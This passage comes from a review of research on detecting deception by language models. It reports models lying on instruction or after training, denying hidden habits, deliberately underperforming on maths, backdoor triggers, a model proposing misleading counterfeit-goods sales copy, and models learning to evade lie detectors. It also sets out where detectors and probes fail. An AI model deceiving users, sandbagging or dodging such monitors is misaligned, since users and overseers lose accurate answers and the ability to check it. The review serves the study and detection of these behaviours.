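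- They used the present tense and third-person pronouns more, while the truthful texts used the past tense and first-person pronouns.

The match was only partial. The deceptive texts tended to sound more positive than the truthful ones, although earlier studies disagree about whether positive or negative emotion is a sign of lying. In English and Dutch, the deceptive texts also used "you" more, in phrases such as "you won't regret it!", which recent research does not treat as a sign of lying. The cues hardly varied with the culture Gemma was imitating, whereas human liars' use of pronouns does vary with culture.

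Gemma also exaggerated the cues. Several features differed at least moderately between its truthful and deceptive texts, while only two of the datasets had any difference that large in the human originals.

A generated lie can contain plenty of textbook cues and still evade a detector trained on human lies. When Papantoniou and colleagues applied classifiers trained on human lies to Gemma's new reviews, accuracy was generally close to or below the baseline, although one Llama model did well on the Italian reviews. On the opinion pieces, the classifiers based on Gemma performed adequately, but the one based on Llama 3.1 did much worse.

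The study is better evidence of what Gemma associates with deceptive writing than of how Gemma deceives. Gemma was prompted to apply suitable linguistic markers, so it may have added the extra hedges just to follow instructions. It also had no experience of any of the products and places it reviewed, many of which were invented, so its "truthful" reviews were no more honest than its deceptive ones.

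### Different kinds of lie

Most of these experiments cover one kind of lie. Kretschmar and colleagues released Liars' Bench in 2025 to test detectors on several kinds. It contains lies and honest answers from four models in seven settings. The settings differ in why the model lies and what it lies about.

In one setting in *Telling FIBS* (2026), the models had learned to answer true-or-false questions about a passage wrongly whenever the prompt began with a trigger, such as a man's first name. In another, the system prompt told the model to lie about whether a statement was correct. The style of the answer would matter little in either setting, because a reader can check the answers against the passage in the first and see the instruction to lie in the second.

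Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, used four other settings. They trained activation probes partly on made-up facts from DolusChat and tested them on Liars' Bench. The table gives the AUCs for their logistic regression probe on Mistral Small 3.1, first at an early layer and then at a deeper one. For the last column, they trained and tested probes on different halves of the same setting, using the model's internal states after a follow-up question about whether it had been deceptive.

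| What the model does | What a reader can see in the transcript | Transferred probe | Probe trained on the same setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tries to convince the user of something false about itself, such as that it is human | The instruction to do so | 0.76, 0.84 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| Denies knowing the user's gender, which it learned in training | Only the denial | 0.40, 0.56 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| Picks a wrong answer to a question about a hazardous subject | The mistake, for a reader who knows the subject | 0.64, 0.31 | 0.75, 0.82 |
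| Denies knowing how to do something hazardous | Only the denial | 0.14, 0.13 | 0.94, 0.95 |

These probes read internal states, and there seem to be no comparable figures by type of lie for detectors based on wording. The probes still provide real examples of all three kinds of failure. The signal largely vanished for lies about the user's gender and reversed for denials of hazardous knowledge, where honest answers scored higher than lies about 86% of the time. The same reversal appeared in the original benchmark for Llama 3.3 70B, with an AUC of 0.12.

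A simpler probe shows the effect of a misplaced threshold. On wrong answers about hazardous subjects, its AUC at the early layer was 0.62, yet it flagged none of the lies. The opposite happened at the deeper layer, where the probe caught 90% of the lies in which the model tried to convince the user of something about itself. Its AUC there was 0.44, so it must have flagged honest answers at least as readily.

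Moustafa and colleagues suggest that a model represents an invented fact and a false denial of dangerous knowledge in opposite ways. The probe may also be partly detecting unsafe behaviour, since in this setting a model answering honestly admits to dangerous knowledge, while the lie resembles a responsible refusal. The reversal was weaker in Gemma 2 27B, with an AUC of 0.35, though the training lies were also more varied.

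Training on a wider variety of lies did not solve the problem. The study compared training on fabrications, exaggerations and omissions separately with training on all three together. The best training set depended on the setting and the layer, but it was never the full mixture. The researchers ran no significance tests, so the exact rankings may not hold up.

Other work has found internal signals that transfer better. *Rift* (2026) found one that carried over between model families, prompt formats and languages, although it could not rule out an effect of prompt length in one of the three families. How a model came to lie may also affect detection, which is a reason to test detectors on both models told to lie and models trained to lie, as *Did you lie?* does.

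### Lies that may leave no trace

Two of the lies in the table are denials of knowledge. Suppose a tenant asks the letting agency's chatbot whether the flat has ever flooded, and it replies, "I don't have any information about that." The same words are the ideal honest answer if the agency's file has no record of flooding, and a lie if it records a flood in March.

If a lying chatbot and an ignorant one are equally likely to produce a sentence, its likelihood ratio is 1, and reading it leaves the odds of deception unchanged. No classifier can tell the two apart from that wording alone, however powerful it is or however long its word list.

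A false story about a burst pipe has to include details, and a liar may choose them differently from someone describing a real event. A denial such as "I don't know" needs no details and is too short for a hedge count to be useful. A model's training data also contains many honest uses of "I don't know", which the model can copy.

Lies about intentions are similar. If the tenant asks whether the chatbot is trying to rush them into signing, an honest chatbot with no sales target and a pushy one can both say, "No, I just want to help you find the right flat." The tenant can't check this answer against a file.

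A particular model might still have a habit of wording that reveals when it is lying. For example, it might say "I don't have any information" when it doesn't know the answer and "I have no information" when it is lying. Researchers could learn this from enough answers already known to be honest or deceptive, but they would have little reason to expect the same habit in another model or in the next version of the same one.

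### Newer models and deliberate disguise

No published study appears to have tested these cues in models released in the second half of 2026. The detective game used GPT-4.1, the comparison of matched long answers used Llama 3 models, and the multilingual study generated its lies with Gemma 2. Newer models might hedge more or less in general, which would shift the threshold, or they might lie without showing any of these cues. Nobody can tell which from the existing results. Since the direction of a cue can change between settings, a developer who wants to use one on a new model needs both known lies and honest answers from that model.

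Even a cue that passes this test may stop working, because speakers can change their wording. Pfründer and colleagues found that a model can rewrite false accounts so that they read as true. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* found that training a model against a lie detector can make it more honest or teach it to avoid detection.

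## Evidence to gather besides wording

A model that disguises its wording may still contradict itself, answer follow-up questions oddly or write down its plan to mislead. Depending on their access, someone checking a suspicious conversation can read the whole transcript, ask further questions, read the model's hidden reasoning or inspect its internal states. A prospective tenant using a letting agency's chatbot can usually do only the first two. The agency may also be able to see the chatbot's reasoning, but inspecting internal states requires a copy of the model.

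All four kinds of evidence can reveal lies that a count of hedges would miss, though none is reliable enough to support an accusation alone. In *Did you lie?*, the most careful recent comparison, a language model that read other models' reasoning did best, but the test favoured this method. Detectors that used follow-up questions or internal states did much worse on models trained to lie than on models told to lie.

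### Reading the whole transcript

A cue count usually treats each answer separately, so it can't detect contradictions between answers. Suppose the agency's chatbot mentions early on that the owner replaced the floor "after the water got in", and later says that the flat has never flooded. A reader who remembers the first answer will doubt the second, even though neither contains a hedge.

Readers don't always use this advantage well. The players in the detective game saw every answer and did only slightly better than guessing. Language models judging single Werewolf speeches did somewhat better, at least when they had examples to compare.

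Kao, Vats and Davis (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Text*, gave an AI reader whole games of Mafia, another name for Werewolf. Copies of GPT-4o played 35 games with ten players each, two of them mafia. Another model, GPT-4-Turbo, read the transcripts, with the roles of eliminated players removed, and named the two players it thought were mafia. It did the same for 28 games between people from an earlier dataset. The table shows how often it named at least one of the two correctly:

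| Transcript up to | Games between models | Games between people |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 31.4% of 35 | 46.4% of 28 |
| Day 2 | 51.4% of 35 | 57.1% of 28 |
| Day 3 | 68.8% of 32 | 73.9% of 23 |
| Day 4 | 78% of 9 | 62.5% of 8 |
| All transcripts | 52.3% of 111 | 58.6% of 87 |
| Random guessing | 37.8% | 40.3% |

It named both correctly in 8.1% of the transcripts from models and 12.6% of those from people. Kao and colleagues conclude that the models were better at deceiving than the people were.

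The evidence for this is thin. The overall difference is 6.4 percentage points, and the standard error would be about 7 points even if every transcript were independent, which they aren't, because the same game appears up to four times, cut off at different days. About 2.5 points of the difference come from the number of players, since some of the human games were smaller and so easier to guess.

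The models also wrote much more than the people did, averaging about 110 words per message compared with about 6, or roughly 29,500 words per game compared with 430. Kao and colleagues acknowledge that the longer transcripts may have overwhelmed the AI reader, but they think this is unlikely because its accuracy rose as it received more days of play. However, each extra day also adds votes and deaths, which could help the reader even if the extra text hurt it. Limiting the models to messages as short as people's would be a better test.

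After the first day, the AI reader did no better than guessing on the models' games, so it seems to have learned very little from the early conversation. Some of its explanations were also unsound. In one game it accused a player, Elliot, partly because he had voted against River, who was mafia. Mafia members rarely vote against each other, so his vote suggested he was innocent. Anyone using an AI reader should therefore check the passages it cites as well as its verdict.

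### Asking unrelated questions

A lie may be only one word long, but a questioner can get much more text from the model afterwards. Asking "Did you just lie?" is the obvious approach, and it failed completely with GPT-3.5, which never admitted to a lie when asked this way. Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *How to Catch an AI Liar*, found that questions with no connection to the lie worked better. Their method had four steps:

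1. Stop the conversation just after the suspected lie.
2. Ask a yes-or-no question from a fixed list of 48, and record the answer.
3. Return the conversation to the point just after the suspected lie and ask the next question, so that the answers can't influence each other.
4. Turn the 48 answers into ones and zeros, and use logistic regression to convert them into a probability that the earlier statement was a lie.

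Twenty-four of the questions were about lying, such as "Does it sometimes feel good to lie?" Ten were factual, such as whether Venezuela is in Asia. The other 14 had no right answer. They included a request to pick randomly between yes and no, and a question in an invented language.

The researchers fitted the regression to answers that GPT-3.5 gave after 1,280 lies and 1,280 truthful statements, keeping 30% of the data for testing. It had told the lies on instruction. They counted a wrong answer as a lie only if the model got the same question right under an ordinary prompt. They then froze the regression and tried it elsewhere:

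| Setting | AUC |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 lying about new topics | above 0.99 |
| Alpaca and Vicuna, two other models, lying on instruction | 0.88 and 0.80 |
| Role-play with a reason to lie but no instruction to | 0.76 |
| Agreeing with a user's wrong answer | 0.42 |

The method seems to detect a tendency to go on lying rather than the lie itself. Its scores had correlations of 0.84 to 0.96 with how likely the model was to lie in its next answers. It raised false alarms when the researchers had told a model to lie but the model had not yet done so. It also missed lies a model had already told when the researchers then told it to be truthful from then on.

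This helps explain why the factual questions did little better than guessing in the role-play, with an AUC of 0.53. A salesperson who lies about a phone's battery has no reason to answer wrongly when asked which continent Venezuela is in.

The detector did better when Pacchiardi and colleagues used the probabilities the model gave to "yes" and "no" instead of its answers. This raised the AUC for detecting agreement with a wrong answer from 0.42 to 0.74, but many companies don't reveal these probabilities. The right threshold also differed between settings. The method was important early work, but the models it was tested on are now several generations old.

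### Asking whether the answer is true

A more direct question is how likely the model thinks its answer is to be correct. Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026), in *Confidently Deceptive*, distinguish this from how firmly the model would defend the answer if someone challenged it. They call the first belief, *b*, and the second commitment, *c*. An honest speaker would normally give similar ratings for both, but a liar may be ready to defend a claim that it considers false. The gap between them is

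*Γ* = *c* − *b*.

The researchers gave three open-weight models, Qwen3-32B, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4.7-Flash, 734 prompts from three benchmarks. With each answer, the model had to rate its belief and its commitment, choosing from ten categories for each. The belief categories ran from "almost certainly incorrect", scored as 0.05, to "almost certainly correct", scored as 0.95. An LLM judge, GPT-5-Nano, read the question, the model's reasoning and the answer, but not the ratings, and labelled each answer as deceptive or not.

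In one case, Qwen played a salesperson selling counterfeit fashion. It proposed describing the product's luxurious qualities without naming a brand, so that buyers would assume it was genuine. Every sentence in such a description could be true and free of hedges. Qwen rated its commitment at 0.75 and its belief at 0.05.

Nobody had asked Qwen for a false answer, so this was emergent deception. The table gives the average ratings for such cases on two of the benchmarks, and how well low ratings identified the deceptive answers:

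| Model and benchmark | Belief (deceptive, other) | Commitment (deceptive, other) | AUC of low belief | AUC of low commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, DeceptionBench | 0.35, 0.81 | 0.56, 0.74 | 0.884 | 0.732 |
| Qwen, MASK | 0.26, 0.71 | 0.46, 0.63 | 0.864 | 0.723 |
| GLM, DeceptionBench | 0.58, 0.80 | 0.61, 0.63 | 0.716 | 0.558 |
| GLM, MASK | 0.26, 0.75 | 0.57, 0.64 | 0.825 | 0.649 |

The belief rating was a better signal than the other rating every time. It also did better than the gap between the two. The abstract lists the highest AUC for emergent deception as 0.89, slightly above the 0.884 in the detailed results.

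Low belief detected instructed deception with an AUC of 0.99, but that figure is less impressive than it looks because it combines answers to all the prompts. On this benchmark, the models almost never deceived under ordinary prompts and usually did when told to give a false answer. A score that only identified which prompt the model had received would also have done very well.

A model told to answer falsely might also rate its answer as false just because of the instruction. To check this, the researchers showed each model its question and answer again in a new conversation, without the instruction. The ratings for instructed deception mostly stayed low, at 0.05 to 0.27. For emergent deception by Qwen and GLM, they were 0.16 to 0.56, compared with 0.77 to 0.81 for answers that were not deceptive.

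This check works for facts already stored in the model. It would not work for the flat, because a new copy of the chatbot would have no information about the flood without the agency's file. The agency would have to ask in the original conversation or supply the file again.

Low belief is also not specific to lying. An honest model may be unsure of a guess, or may openly label an answer as false and then rate it as false. Conversely, a model may deceive while reporting high belief. On DeceptionBench, GPT-OSS's belief was about as high for deceptive answers (0.78) as for the others (0.76), though only 27 of its deceptive answers had usable ratings.

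All these AUCs measure agreement with the LLM judge. Its labels matched human labels fairly well, but its agreement with three other language models was moderate at best (κ between 0.39 and 0.63).

### Why firm answers deserve checking

Commitment is a poor way to detect deception, but people tend to expect deceptive answers with more commitment to influence them more. Asad and colleagues showed participants pairs of deceptive answers to the same prompt, without the commitment ratings, and asked which was more likely to influence their own thinking or decisions. The participants chose the answer with the higher commitment in 37 of 47 pairs, which the paper reports as 78% (95% interval, 64% to 89%).

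One answer in each pair came from the original Qwen and the other from a version the researchers had trained to favour unethical choices. The result suggests that users are most likely to accept the deceptive answers a model is readiest to defend. It doesn't show that commitment itself persuaded anyone, because the two versions may have written differently in other ways.

Commitment was easy to raise through training. Training on examples with no instruction to deceive and no confidence ratings raised the share of Qwen's deceptive answers on DeceptionBench with very high commitment from 5% to 40%, while its average belief hardly changed.

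The belief signal was weaker in the Liars' Bench models trained to answer wrongly in response to a trigger, such as a woman's first name. In the six cases where the trigger worked well enough to study, the models' average belief in their false answers ranged from 0.45 to 0.87. Low belief still helped to identify the false answers in five cases, with AUCs between 0.62 and 0.85. In the sixth, a version of Qwen2.5 72B rated its false answers at 0.87 and its correct ones at 0.89, so the ratings were useless for telling them apart.

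It isn't clear that the sixth model was lying. It may have come to treat the false answer as true, or learned to produce it automatically, as Smith and colleagues warned could happen. In that case the rating was right not to indicate a lie, but a user would still get a false answer with no warning. The researchers did not test a model trained to give misleading ratings, which would be a more direct way to defeat the method.

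### Reading the model's reasoning

A model's reasoning can show why it gave an answer, which is hard to tell from the answer alone. If the agency's chatbot writes "The file shows a flood in March, but mentioning it could lose the tenant" and then denies the flood, the reviewer has evidence that the chatbot knew about the flood and had a motive to hide it.

*Did you lie?*, a June 2026 paper from the UK AI Security Institute, tests how much this helps by comparing four detectors on two kinds of lying. For the first, the researchers told 31 open-weight models to lie about trivia questions that the models could answer correctly. These models ranged from 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers a model learns in training. For the second, the researchers built 13 model organisms from two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models.

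These model organisms had hidden habits and denied them when asked. Some invented academic citations in answers about AI safety, some deliberately did badly on maths questions in English, and some assumed every user was a woman, or every user was a man. The researchers made them by describing the habit in a prompt and recording how the model behaved. They then trained the model on edited versions of those recordings without the prompt.

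The researchers kept only conversations in which the reasoning showed the hidden belief, to guard against merely learned responses. They also looked for effects of the belief in other tasks. When translating a sentence about a trip to the bakery into French, one model used feminine word endings for the speaker because it took the user to be a woman. When the user asked directly about their gender, the model wrote in its reasoning that it knew, but answered, "I don't have any information about your gender."

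In these indirect tests, the models based on Qwen 3.6 acted on the gender they had learned 78% of the time, compared with 60% for those based on Qwen 3.5. The models that underperformed at maths mentioned doing so in their reasoning on 94% of new questions.

The wording of this denial shows no sign of deception, but one of the four detectors, an LLM judge (GPT-5.5 Pro), also read the reasoning. The judge saw the whole transcript except the system prompt and rated its confidence that the model was lying from 0 to 10. A rating of 8 or more counted as a lie.

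On the trained models, the judge had a balanced accuracy of 0.82. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies it caught and the share of honest answers it passed, so guessing would give 0.5.

The researchers warn that part of this success comes from how they chose the conversations. They discarded those in which the reasoning did not reveal the model's belief, so the judge always had evidence to find, and the test excluded any model that planned its lie without writing the plan down. They also did not tell any model to make its reasoning look innocent, so 0.82 is probably too high for a model that hides its intentions in its reasoning as well.

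### Inspecting internal states

Activation probes can in principle detect a lie that leaves no sign in the answer or the reasoning. *Did you lie?* tested two such probes. The Apollo probe, based on a method from the research group Apollo Research, averages a score over the words of the answer. The researchers' own probe reads the model's internal state as it answers yes or no to "did you lie?", so it can detect a lie even if the model answers no. The paper also tested an updated version of Pacchiardi and colleagues' method, using the probabilities of "yes" and "no".

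| Detector | Balanced accuracy, told to lie | Balanced accuracy, trained to lie | AUC, trained to lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.75 |

The researchers fitted these detectors to each model separately, so the drop does not come from transferring a detector between models. Part of the drop comes from the threshold. The Apollo probe still ranked lies above honest answers 75% of the time, but its threshold was set on ordinary conversations and was wrong for the trained models.

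Detection also depends on the kind of lie. The Apollo probe and the unrelated questions did little better than guessing on the secret about gender even when the researchers created it with a prompt instead of training, so training alone can't explain their failure. The "Did you lie?" probe scored 0.85 on the prompted version, which suggests that training caused its decline on the trained version.

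All the detectors, including the judge, tended to do better on more capable models when those models were told to lie. The researchers could not say whether this would hold for trained lies, since they had tested those on only two closely related models. They conclude that current detectors can't support highly confident claims about what a model believes.

*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that a better all-purpose probe would solve the problem. The researchers gave Gemma 2 9B an instruction to be either honest or deceptive, followed by the same unfinished statement, such as "The blue whale is the...". They trained a probe to detect which instruction the model had received. They then varied the instructions to cover 16 kinds of deception, including bluffing, concealment and white lies.

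Across 2,000 probes, the choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, and the choice of training facts only 2.5%. The average AUCs on ten sets of deceptive and honest answers were:

| Probe | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| Standard instructions to be honest or deceptive | 0.689 |
| Best single probe for all ten sets | 0.721 |
| Best probe for each set | 0.797 |

The last figure is somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose the best probe for each set after seeing the results. They therefore generated examples of each of the 16 kinds of deception and tested the probe designed for that kind. It beat the standard probe for 12 of the 16, which suggests that knowing what kind of lie to expect usually helps, but it was among the three best probes for only 8.

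The standard probe also flagged fiction and some truthful answers. In one example, Gemma played a Boeing spokesperson instructed to protect the company's reputation. An airline executive asked whether Boeing had known about software problems with the 737 MAX before two crashes. Gemma answered truthfully, but the standard probe flagged the answer as deceptive. A probe trained on outright lies classified it correctly. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the standard probe may flag honest answers as deceptive when the role calls for a lie.

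Investigators may have many internal signals to choose from. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) trained a probe on arguments for right and wrong answers, removed the pattern it had used, and trained another. They repeated this about 20 times with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, and nearly 100 times with a 14-billion-parameter one, before the probes did no better than guessing. Some of these patterns may have more to do with following an instruction to argue for a wrong answer than with deception.

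A signal that appears when a model judges an answer may be absent when it writes one. Asad and colleagues found a pattern in Qwen and GPT-OSS that identified deceptive answers with an AUC of 0.92 to 0.96 when the models were asked to recognise them. When the models were writing deceptive answers, the same pattern did no better than randomly chosen patterns.

### Combining the evidence in one case

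Suppose a prospective tenant asks the agency's chatbot whether the flat has ever flooded. It replies, "I'm not aware of any flooding. Older buildings can have the odd bit of damp. Is there a particular room you have in mind?" The agency's wording detector, which has 69% accuracy, flags the conversation, and a reviewer reads it.

The reviewer can update the probability of deception after each piece of evidence, using likelihood ratios as before:

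| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Probability of deception |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | | 1% |
| The wording detector flags the conversation | 2.2 | 2.2% |
| The file records a flood, and the chatbot had read the file | 100 | 69% |
| The chatbot rates its answer as probably incorrect | 2 | 82% |
| An LLM judge says that the reasoning shows a lie | 4.6 | 95% |

The reviewer first reads the whole transcript and checks the file, which records the flood in March. A log shows that the chatbot opened the file before it answered. Its denial of the flood is therefore false, and it had the correct information, though it could have overlooked the entry. The ratio of 100 comes from assuming that a deceptive chatbot would deny the flood half the time and that an honest one would do so by mistake once in 200 times. Both rates are invented for the example, and they matter more than any of its other numbers.

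Next, the reviewer returns to the point just after the answer and asks the chatbot how likely the answer is to be correct. The chatbot says it is probably incorrect. If this question worked as well as it did for Qwen on DeceptionBench, and the scores followed normal distributions, a low rating would have a likelihood ratio of about 4. The reviewer uses 2 because an honest chatbot that had overlooked the flood might notice its mistake when asked.

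Finally, the reviewer gives the reasoning to an LLM judge. If the judge recognises lies and honest answers equally well, a balanced accuracy of 0.82 means a likelihood ratio of 0.82/0.18, or about 4.6. The reviewer should also read the reasoning. A sentence about losing the tenant would be stronger evidence than the judge's verdict, while a sentence like "The file doesn't mention any floods" would point to an honest mistake.

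The reviewer leaves out activation probes, because the agency has no confirmed lies from this chatbot to test one on.

The 95% is probably somewhat too high, because the low rating and the judge's verdict may both reflect the same line in the chatbot's reasoning.

The result also depends heavily on how often an honest chatbot would overlook the flood. If it did so once in 20 times instead of once in 200, the final probability would be 67%. Without the file, the other three pieces of evidence would raise the probability from 1% to only 17%.

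A fair conclusion is that this answer was probably deceptive, with a chance between 67% and 95% depending on how often the chatbot misreads its files. The agency could narrow this range by removing the chatbot's sales target and asking it about 200 recorded floods and leaks in other flats. About one mistaken denial would support the 95% figure, and about ten would support 67%.
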